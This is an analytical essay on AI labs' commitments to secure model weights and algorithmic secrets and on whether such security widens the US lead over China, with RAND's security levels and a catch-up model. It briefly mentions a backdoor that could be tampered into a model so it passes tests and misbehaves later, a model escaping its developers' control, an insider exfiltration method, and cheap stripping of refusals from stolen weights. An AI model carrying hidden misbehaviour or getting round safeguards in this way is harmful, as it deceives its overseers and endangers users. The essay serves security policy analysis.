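# AI lab security commitments and the Western lead over China

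## The commitments labs make about security, and the argument that they widen the Western lead

AI lab security commitments are public promises by companies that train advanced AI models to protect those models, and the methods behind them, from theft. Most large Western labs (those in the United States or an allied country whose models are at or near the best available) now make some form of this promise. Security is one of several voluntary safety measures, which also include testing models for dangerous abilities before release and halting development when a risk grows too large. Many officials and companies hold that safety measures slow Western labs down and so help their competitors in China. Supporters of strong security think it protects the Western lead, meaning the number of months by which the best Western models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, because it stops rivals from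 catching up through theft. If they are right, security may be the safety commitment that a lab can most easily defend to people who care mainly about staying ahead of China.

### What a lab has to protect

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called model weights. During training, an algorithm running on thousands of chips processes huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or retrain it, for example to remove the refusals its developer built in.

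Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which is nearly all of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so they are hard to copy unnoticed. But customers expect constant online access to the model, which limits how far a lab can isolate it from the internet. RAND lists 38 ways to attack the weights, including unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribery and armed break-in.

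The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The other thing worth stealing is a lab's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques and know-how for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights. They include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it more cheaply. One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this method before it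 was published could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though the theft would not have given it a new model to run.

Stolen weights immediately give the thief one working model, while a stolen technique can improve several generations of models, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

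The best-known theft so far involved this second kind of secret. A US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, for China's benefit (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

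### Why a pause or a delayed release may help a rival

In this debate, restraint means accepting a disadvantage or limit on one's own AI development for the sake of safety. The worry is that it shrinks the lead. Suppose a Western lab is eight months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and pauses for six months to study a risk. If the rival keeps working and follows the Western lab's path at the same pace, the lead is two months when the pause ends. Delaying a release sets the lab back less, because research can continue internally, but the lab forgoes customers and revenue in the meantime. Both choices benefit a competitor that has promised nothing, or whose promise nobody trusts.

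American politicians and companies often make this case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the reasoning, collects examples. One speaker at a congressional hearing said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and spare developers European-style rules. OpenAI has warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The paper argues that tying AI leadership to national security in this way produces an almost irresistible argument against regulation.

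In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. A restricted release is a mixed case for the competition argument because it costs the lab sales but also keeps rivals from querying the model and training their own on its answers, a practice called distillation.

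### Five levels of security

The argument depends heavily on how much security a lab promises, since "security" can mean anything from a password policy to a guarded bunker. RAND proposed a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Login with a second factor besides the password |
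| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A programme to detect insiders who might steal |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network |

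Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but is more cautious about SL5, where one "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The important boundary for the China question is between SL3 and SL4. A company that bribes an engineer for a rival's code is roughly an SL3 problem. A targeted operation by China's Ministry of State Security belongs at SL4, or at SL5 if Beijing has made the lab a top priority.

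Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, with the same five classes of attacker. A lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### How weight protection became a standard promise

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to fund the protection of their proprietary, unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders. Companies would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, and set up a programme to detect insider threats, according to JD Supra's *White House Announces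 Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

The research organisation GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the head of the National Security Agency and the US cyberspace ambassador had both already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models to get ahead.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies repeated the weight-security pledge in almost the same words. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further than the White House list in two ways. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and explain which measures, including "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", would keep the risks below them. Each would also publish a safety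 framework before the next summit, in France. In the same document, the companies promised a strong form of restraint. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments too. Zhipu.ai was among the original sixteen signatories, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. A separate set of Chinese industry commitments uses similar language, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These commitments are also voluntary, so a Western lab deciding whether to pause cannot rely on them much.

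Companies then turned the joint pledges into individual ones by publishing their own frameworks. Anthropic had published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve that existed by December 2025. Eleven contained commitments to secure model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies seem more willing to commit to security than to halting development, though all twelve also promised safeguards on the models they deploy.

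The frameworks differ in which attackers they are meant to stop. xAI committed to stopping motivated non-state thieves. Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models covered criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Google DeepMind recommended up to Security Level 4, on a scale modelled on RAND's, for models that could automate AI research, but added that the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

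These promises mostly omit algorithmic secrets. The White House and Seoul pledges mention only unreleased weights. The framework from G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is unusual in listing "key algorithmic secrets" alongside weights.

Outsiders can also see little of how labs keep the promises they do make. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen White House signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 17% for weight security, against 53% across all eight commitments. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero on weight security. The scores are low partly because the study counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences private. Some signatories also largely do not develop models. Still, the scores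 show that in most cases the public had only the company's word to go on.

### The argument in its strongest form

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument most fully in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a few years. He thought labs were protecting the means of building it about as well as a start-up protects its business software.

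He worried most about China stealing the weights of a Western model that could do AI research by itself. However far behind it had been, China could then set thousands of copies to work on building still better AI, and the Western lead would vanish. Securing weights against a determined state takes years of preparation, so a lab that doesn't start until it has such a model must either continue and let China have the results, or stop until the security is ready and risk losing the lead that way.

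For the near term, though, Aschenbrenner cared more about algorithmic secrets. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute, or processing power, needed to train a model to a given level by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. That adds up to a factor of ten over two years and a hundred over four. If American labs were years ahead in technique and could keep it to themselves, their secrets would be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. US export controls on chips, by comparison, raised Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold. He thought it made little sense to impose those controls, at great cost to American investors, while leaving the secrets unprotected.

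Aschenbrenner cites a precedent from the Second World War. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. German physicists had made a faulty measurement of graphite and, with no published figure to check it against, chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed their bomb project.

Aschenbrenner gives two replies to the objection that security slows a lab down. First, he argues that the objection confuses a lab's interest with its country's. A single lab that accepts a 10% slowdown may fall behind its American competitors, but if every American lab accepts it, the country's lead still grows at 90% of full speed, whereas it would have no lead if everything leaked. This compares total leakage with none, so the argument's strength depends on how close reality is to those extremes. Second, he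 expects the government to force a security crackdown eventually, and he argues that labs that have tightened security gradually will lose less research time to it than labs that start from nothing.

The last step in the argument is that a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. A leader one or two years ahead could spend perhaps six extra months making sure that a very powerful system behaves as intended, whereas a leader only one or two months ahead would have to race.

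Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take a similar view of theft but make less drastic assumptions. Their 2025 paper, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, puts the American lead at only seven to ten months and argues that keeping it depends on guarding "internal models", which labs test and use before release or never release at all. These are the most capable models in existence, and some help to build the next generation.

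Their article in The Cipher Brief also describes "take and transfer", a way for a thief short of chips to profit. A Chinese lab could steal a large model and use distillation to pass its abilities to a smaller one that is cheap to run. The lab would then have got round the export controls and could undercut the American company using abilities that company paid to develop. They also warn that an intruder could tamper with a model during training so that it passes its tests and misbehaves later. In security terms, a lab needs both confidentiality (protection against copying) and integrity (protection against tampering).

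Covino, Delaney and Aschenbrenner all see limits to relying on labs' promises. Covino and Delaney hold that companies cannot stop a state attacker alone, and ask for government help with threat intelligence and security guidance. Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, if it made that its first priority. He thinks private companies could hold off ordinary economic espionage, which would give the government time to build up the remaining protection.

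### Four premises and two conclusions

Put together, the argument has four premises.

1. Chinese labs gain much from theft. What they steal has to be worth a good deal more than what they would get anyway, from their own research or from other kinds of leakage, such as hiring, publication and distillation through ordinary customer access.
2. A security commitment cuts theft substantially. The promise has to change what the lab does, and the change has to stop the attackers who matter.
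3. The commitment costs less speed than it saves in lead. If the new rules slow the lab's research by three months, they have to deny Chinese labs more than three months of progress.
4. A longer lead is good for safety. Western labs have to use at least some of the extra time for caution.

Aschenbrenner argues for all four claims. Covino and Delaney mainly support the claim about how much China gains from theft. They do not estimate how much security would slow a lab's research, and they are concerned more with national advantage than with the safety of AI itself.

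People draw two conclusions from these premises, often together. The first is that security widens the lead, or at least keeps it from shrinking. This is a claim about competition, and it depends on premises 1, 2 and 3 but not on premise 4, because someone who thinks a long American lead would be dangerous could still agree that security produces one.

The other conclusion is that security is the safety commitment easiest to defend under competition with China. The strongest version of this needs all four premises, because security has to help with the race and that help has to make AI safer. It also needs evidence that pauses, delayed releases and pre-release testing fare worse. None of the four premises provides this, because showing that security helps the lead does not show that the other commitments hurt it.

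A more modest version of the argument requires weaker assumptions. Security might slow a lab by slightly more than it saves in lead, so that premise 3 fails, but still slow it far less than a six-month pause would. It might also make AI safer in ways unrelated to the lead. Aschenbrenner says it keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states and helps contain a model that escapes its developers' control. Someone who rejects premise 4 could defend a security commitment on those grounds alone, though the argument would no longer be that security is good because it keeps the West ahead.

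In either version of the argument, premises 2 and 3 must be true of the same level of security. On RAND's scale, the measures that burden a lab least are at SL1 and SL2, while the protection that would stop a determined Chinese intelligence service starts at SL4. An argument that assumes the light burden of the lower levels and the protection of the higher ones doesn't establish either conclusion.

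## When protecting secrets widens a lead and when it shrinks it

Security slows both sides. Chinese labs learn less from the leader, and the leader's own researchers work more slowly under the new rules. The argument's third premise is that a security commitment preserves more of the lead than it loses by slowing the leader's research. Whether that is true depends on which side the commitment slows more. A small model from growth economics can compare the two effects. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them well.

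### How a follower catches up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why education pays off most when technology is changing fast. Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier, apparently because they could tell which ones were promising. Nelson and Phelps proposed that the technology people use catches up with the best known technology at a speed proportional to the gap between them, because people who are further behind have more to copy.

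If the best technology keeps improving at a steady pace, the gap in this model never closes. It settles at a size that is larger when the best technology improves faster and smaller when people are better at absorbing new methods. In the long run, education changes how far people lag behind the best technology but not how fast they advance.

Nelson and Phelps's follower only copies, whereas a Chinese AI lab also does research of its own, so the AI version needs one more term. Progress is in months, one month being what the leader achieves in a month at its normal speed. The leader makes g months of progress a year, and the follower makes c months a year by its own research. Leakage (theft, hiring, publication, distillation and so on) closes a fraction λ of the gap each year. If the gap is G, it changes each year by

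g − c − λG.

When the gap is small, little leaks and the leader pulls away. As the gap grows there is more to learn from the leader, so the follower speeds up. The gap stops changing when the follower moves as fast as the leader, which happens at

G = (g − c)/λ.

With g = 12, c = 8 and λ = 0.5, the gap is 8 months. The follower makes 8 months of progress a year by itself and gets another 4 from leakage, a third of its total. Eight months is within the range of published estimates of the American lead, though these vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts the lead at seven months, and the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three.

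### The break-even slowdown

Now the leader adopts a security commitment that slows its research by a fraction s. Theft makes up a share t of all leakage, and the commitment stops a fraction q of it. The leader's speed falls to g(1 − s) and the leakage rate falls to λ(1 − qt), so the gap settles at

[g(1 − s) − c] / [λ(1 − qt)].

This is wider than the old gap if g − c − gs is greater than (g − c)(1 − qt). Subtracting g − c from both sides and dividing by g gives the condition

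s < q × t × (g − c)/g.

At the original steady gap, (g − c)/g is the share of the follower's progress that comes from leakage. Multiplying that by t gives the share that comes from theft, and multiplying again by q gives the share that security removes. So security widens the lead if it slows the leader by a smaller percentage than it slows the follower.

In the example, leakage accounts for a third of the follower's progress. If theft is 30% of leakage, it accounts for 10% of the follower's progress, and a commitment that stops half of all theft reduces that progress by 5%. The break-even slowdown is therefore 5%. If theft is 60% of leakage, the break-even slowdown doubles to 10%.

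| Slowdown of the leader | Steady gap if theft is 30% of leakage | Steady gap if theft is 60% of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 months | 11.4 months |
| 2% | 8.8 months | 10.7 months |
| 5% | 8.0 months | 9.7 months |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 8.0 months |

A slowdown cuts the lead's growth by a larger percentage than it cuts the leader's progress, because the lead grows only by the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead without leakage would still grow at 90% of full speed after a 10% slowdown holds only if the follower makes no progress. If the follower makes 8 months of progress a year and the slowdown cuts the leader's from 12 months to 10.8, the lead grows by 2.8 months a year instead of 4, which is 70% of full speed. The lead still grows, and without leakage it would never level off. But stopping theft alone would not stop all leakage.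 If theft accounts for 30% of leakage, even perfect protection against it justifies a slowdown of at most 10%.

The leakage rate λ drops out of the condition, so whether security widens the lead depends on why the lead is its current size, not on the size itself. For example, a lead of 2.5 months, in the middle of the Asia Society's range, could be small because leakage is fast. With c still at 8, the break-even slowdown would still be 5%. If the lead is instead small because Chinese labs' own research is nearly as fast as the leader's, and λ is still 0.5, then c must be 10.75 and the break-even slowdown falls to about 1.6%.

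The gap measures capability, not calendar time. A leader that slows by 5% but keeps its gap of 8 months of progress needs about 8.4 calendar months to cover that distance, and so does the follower. If we instead measure the lead by how many months later the follower reaches the same level, the break-even slowdown in the example is about 7%. Security therefore looks somewhat better when we compare release dates than when we compare what the models can do. The capability gap is probably the better measure for someone worried about a military advantage, while calendar time may matter more to someone who wants time to study a dangerous system.

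If security stops half of all theft, the lead moves only about a third of the way to its new steady level in the first year, so an early setback can take a long time to recover from. For example, if installing the new security halts research for three months, the lead falls from 8 months to about 5.2. Even if security then halves theft without slowing research any further, the lead takes about another two and a half years to return to 8 months.

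### What a single large theft does

Theft of weights may close the gap suddenly rather than gradually. If a thief copied the leader's best model and the methods behind it, an 8-month gap would fall to zero immediately. The leader's research would still be faster, so the leader would start to pull ahead again. After y years the gap would be 8 × (1 − e^(−0.5y)) months, or about 3.1 months after one year and 5.1 after two.

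RAND warned that the theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could "compress years of AI progress for adversaries". In the example, one theft gives the follower 8 months of the leader's progress, which would have taken the follower a year to make on its own. A theft would save several years only if the lead were bigger or the follower's own research were slower.

Repeated theft is much more damaging than a single theft. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that America's spending and talent count for nothing if China can steal the weights or the key secrets. After one theft, the leader's faster research rebuilds the lead. But a theft of this size every year would hold the gap to about 1.7 months on average, which comes close to his claim. Ending such thefts would benefit the leader even if it meant a 20% slowdown, since its lead would settle at 3.2 months. Security can therefore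 justify a much larger slowdown if it stops regular thefts of whole models than if it reduces a trickle of secrets.

The date of a theft matters because a lead is worth more at some times than at others. Suppose the lead will matter most in three years, perhaps because AI will then be able to do most AI research. A theft today would still leave a gap of 6.2 months at that point, a theft two years from now would leave 3.1 months, and a theft six months before that point would leave only 1.8. Security that delays a theft without preventing it may therefore leave the leader worse off if the thief gets only one good chance, but it helps if the thief can steal repeatedly, because an early theft then doesn't prevent later ones.

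Faster AI research makes a late theft even worse, because the thief gets a tool for doing research as well as a finished product. AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, estimates that the weights of a fictional American model called Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. If such a model made only the leader 50% faster, g would rise to 18 and the gap would head towards 20 months. If the follower stole the model and had the chips to use it fully, c would also rise, from 8 to 12, and the gap would head towards 12 months. The theft would remove the existing lead and reduce the lead the leader could rebuild.

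China's leaders face this choice of timing in the scenario. Their hackers expect to get only one chance, because the American company will notice the theft and improve its defences. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk no longer being able to get in. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal its successor, Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic research.

### How published forecasts treat leakage

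Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, applies nearly the same model to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which studies how long the United States and China could keep up an agreement to pause AI development. For a leader moving at a steady speed, his formula for the gap is identical to (g − c)/λ. His numbers are more favourable to security, though. In his model, the follower starts six months behind, leakage closes 10.6% of the gap every month, and 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from leakage. Using 81% instead of a third, with the same assumptions about theft, raises the break-even slowdown from 5% to about 12%.

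Gan infers the 81% from the AI Futures Project's judgement that such a follower would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because leakage tapers off as the follower gets close, leaving only its own research. If it takes twice as long as the original lead, the follower must have been relying heavily on the leader. But the inference is sensitive to its inputs. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from leakage, with a break-even slowdown of about 14%. An eight-month lead implies 58%, with a break-even slowdown of about 9%.

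Gan also estimates how much better protection would lengthen the follower's catch-up time. Halving leakage, which represents "algorithmic security" in his model, lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which represents chip restrictions, lengthens it to only 13.5. He doesn't model the drawbacks of either measure. If theft is 30% of leakage, even stopping all theft wouldn't halve the total. The 15% cut in leakage from the worked example would add about one month to the catch-up time in Gan's constant-speed version.

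In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal algorithmic secrets continually and the weights of a leading model once. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out the assumptions about security and research speed. OpenBrain and DeepCent are fictional stand-ins for the leading American and Chinese AI companies. Research speeds are given as multiples of the pace people would manage without AI's help.

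| Date | OpenBrain's research speed | DeepCent's research speed | Security of OpenBrain's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | SL2 |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | SL3 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | SL3 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | SL4 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | SL5 |

Dean expects OpenBrain to keep DeepCent about six months behind until the theft, which succeeds because OpenBrain's defences are still at SL3. OpenBrain gets strong security only afterwards, with the government's help. He rates the protection of algorithmic secrets lower, at level 2 in December 2026 and level 3 in August 2027.

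In AI 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August 2027, six months after the theft. The catch-up model gives a similar figure of about 1.3 months half a year after a theft, assuming a steady gap of six months and λ at 0.5. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since DeepCent falls behind again in the scenario mainly because it has about half as much computing power as OpenBrain and runs the stolen model at half the pace. The scenario also measures the lead in calendar months. OpenBrain's research speed rises from 10 to 25 times the human pace between June and August, so it makes between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two months, and a lead that is shorter in calendar time can be much larger in capability.

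Dean based some of his forecasts on polls at AI security workshops. At one in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030, and two disagreed. Ten participants in a later session gave the US government a 47% chance of discovering a 2027 theft within a month. These groups were small, and people who choose to attend AI security events may worry about theft more than most. If the participants are right about detection, a lab could lose its lead and keep planning as though it still had one.

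The scenario's dates may well be too early. In it, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave mid-2028 as his median for a similar milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later date gives labs more time to improve their security before the most valuable models exist, but it also gives Chinese labs more time to catch up by other means.

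The forecasters expect the United States to stay ahead even after a successful theft. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why China remains three to six months behind through 2028 in the scenario. It says "it all comes down to compute", since the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It also questions how much secrecy can help, because methods leak in many ways and too harsh a crackdown would drive many researchers away.

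Anthropic is more hopeful about a long lead, and says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in 12 to 24 months by stopping Chinese labs from evading export controls and distilling American models. With c and g as in the worked example, leakage would have to fall by a third for a 12-month lead and by two thirds for a 24-month lead. Stopping every theft would cut it by 30%, so a lead of the size Anthropic describes would also require slower Chinese research or closing other routes, and its proposal relies on both.

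### What the catch-up model leaves out

The model keeps the follower's own research speed fixed. But a lab that can no longer copy may put more effort into its own research, and could get better at it as a result. In the worked example, security that halves theft initially sets the follower back 0.6 months of progress a year. If the follower makes up half of this through extra research, the leader's break-even slowdown falls from 5% to 2.5%. If it makes up all of it, no slowdown is worth accepting. However, a follower with few researchers may have nobody to spare for extra research.

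This calculation accounts for chip limits only through the follower's speed. A thief with few chips can run far fewer copies of a stolen model than the leader can, so a theft may close the gap in the best available model but leave most of the leader's research advantage in place. The assumption that theft cuts the lead to zero is therefore a worst case. Tighter chip controls could also widen the lead. If they cut c by 10%, from 8 to 7.2, the steady gap would grow to 9.6 months, slightly more than it would if security halved theft without slowing the leader's research. Chip controls have drawbacks of their own, but they don't directly slow the leader's researchers.

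The model also has only one leader, whereas several American labs are close to each other. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors, and China has spies in all of them. If one lab keeps the spies out, they can steal an AI nearly as good from another. The fraction q then depends on what the other labs do, and one lab's promise may lower it very little.

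The formula for the steady gap works only if the leader's research is faster than the follower's own. If c equals g, an 8-month lead shrinks towards zero and security can only slow the decline. With λ at 0.5, the lead after a year would be 4.9 months without security and 5.2 months if security halved theft without slowing the leader. If security also slowed the leader by 2%, the lead after a year would be about 5.0 months, still slightly larger than without security. But the leader's research would now be permanently slower than the follower's own, and the follower would overtake it after about six years. Gan proves more generally that a leader in this position always loses its lead eventually, unless it reaches the end of the race first.

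## What Chinese labs gain from theft and from other routes

Theft helps a Chinese lab only if it provides something the lab would not soon have had anyway. How much it helps depends on how far behind the lab is and what it already gets without breaking in. In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. US officials say that Chinese labs learn from American models on a huge scale by asking them questions.

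### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones use the same method. Researchers give models from both countries a set of tests, combine the results into one score, and check when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index of many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to Digital Today, it used nine benchmarks in five areas and found the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out the previous August. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made a similar comparison for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

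| Estimate by | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

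Epoch's second figure covers open-weight models from any country, but Chinese companies now make most of the best ones.

A lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability. Epoch AI measured the four-month lag as 8 points on its index and found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, four months would add only about 5 points, so American models must have improved unusually fast in early 2026. A follower improving at the normal pace would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

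Reports of near parity often measure the gap in performance scores rather than months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, puts it at around 3%. These percentages can't be converted directly into months. Two models that both score near the top of an easy test may score far apart on a harder one.

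The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks. It could not complete the hardest levels of a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model that learns from another's answers may learn little about tasks that the other model seldom answers in full.

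The gap in cybersecurity then narrowed quickly. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese AI models with the House select committee on China, concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security. But because five months is not much less than six, the Zhipu comparison is better evidence that a six-month lead was never very safe than that the lead has collapsed.

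Nobody knows whether the lag will keep shrinking. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation may widen it to as much as nine months. All these estimates compare only released models. If American labs hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lead is longer than the published figures, and a thief would want those unreleased models most.

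### The shortage of chips

Chinese labs are much further behind in computing power than in the quality of their models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and the gap with OpenAI is even wider, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls China's deficit in computing power "large and growing".

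Buying Chinese chips does not solve Chinese labs' shortage of computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Egypt Independent that AI developers "can't get the volume", because US restrictions also limit how many chips Chinese manufacturers can make. President Trump has approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations old, but Beijing had not cleared its import. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

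The Chinese models are strikingly good given that shortage. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored 145 on the index against Grok's 147. Epoch marks its estimate for Grok as speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in computation. Something other than chips is making up most of the difference. It could be clever engineering, the ordinary advantage of coming second, or material taken from American labs, and these possibilities have very different implications for premise 1.

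### What stolen weights let a thief do

A thief who copies the weights of a leading model can do four things that a paying customer cannot, or cannot do freely.

To run a stolen model, the thief needs servers with enough memory to hold several terabytes of model weights. The thief also needs software written for that model's design, and has to steal or rebuild it. The model then works as well as it does for its owner. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says the thief avoids needing a world-class team, months of research, and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

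The thief can also retrain the model and cheaply remove its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and a thief has the same kind of access to a stolen model's weights.

A third use of stolen weights is distillation without the limits customers face. A customer who trains a model on Claude's or GPT's answers has to avoid detection and pay for every query, and sees only what the company chooses to show. Someone with the weights can read all the reasoning the model writes out and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. Those probabilities provide the model being trained with much more information than the chosen word alone. Google researchers built the original distillation method around them in 2015.

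Running a stolen model to produce text for distillation takes few chips. Anthropic has reported 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies tried to distil its models. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, the total would be 32 billion tokens. A thief could produce that many for less than $160,000, based on RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs. Newer models write much longer answers, so the real cost might be many times higher, but still small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

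Finally, the thief can inspect the model's design, because the file's structure shows how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. It shows much less about what data the lab used, in what order it trained on them, or which experiments failed. Toner counts these training recipes as algorithmic secrets, separate from the model.

Stealing a model's file doesn't give a lab the chips to use the model widely. A few servers are enough to distil the model or hunt for software flaws with it, but serving millions of customers or running thousands of copies as AI researchers takes a large share of a data centre. A company that has to turn away subscribers to its own model for lack of chips would have the same trouble with a stolen one.

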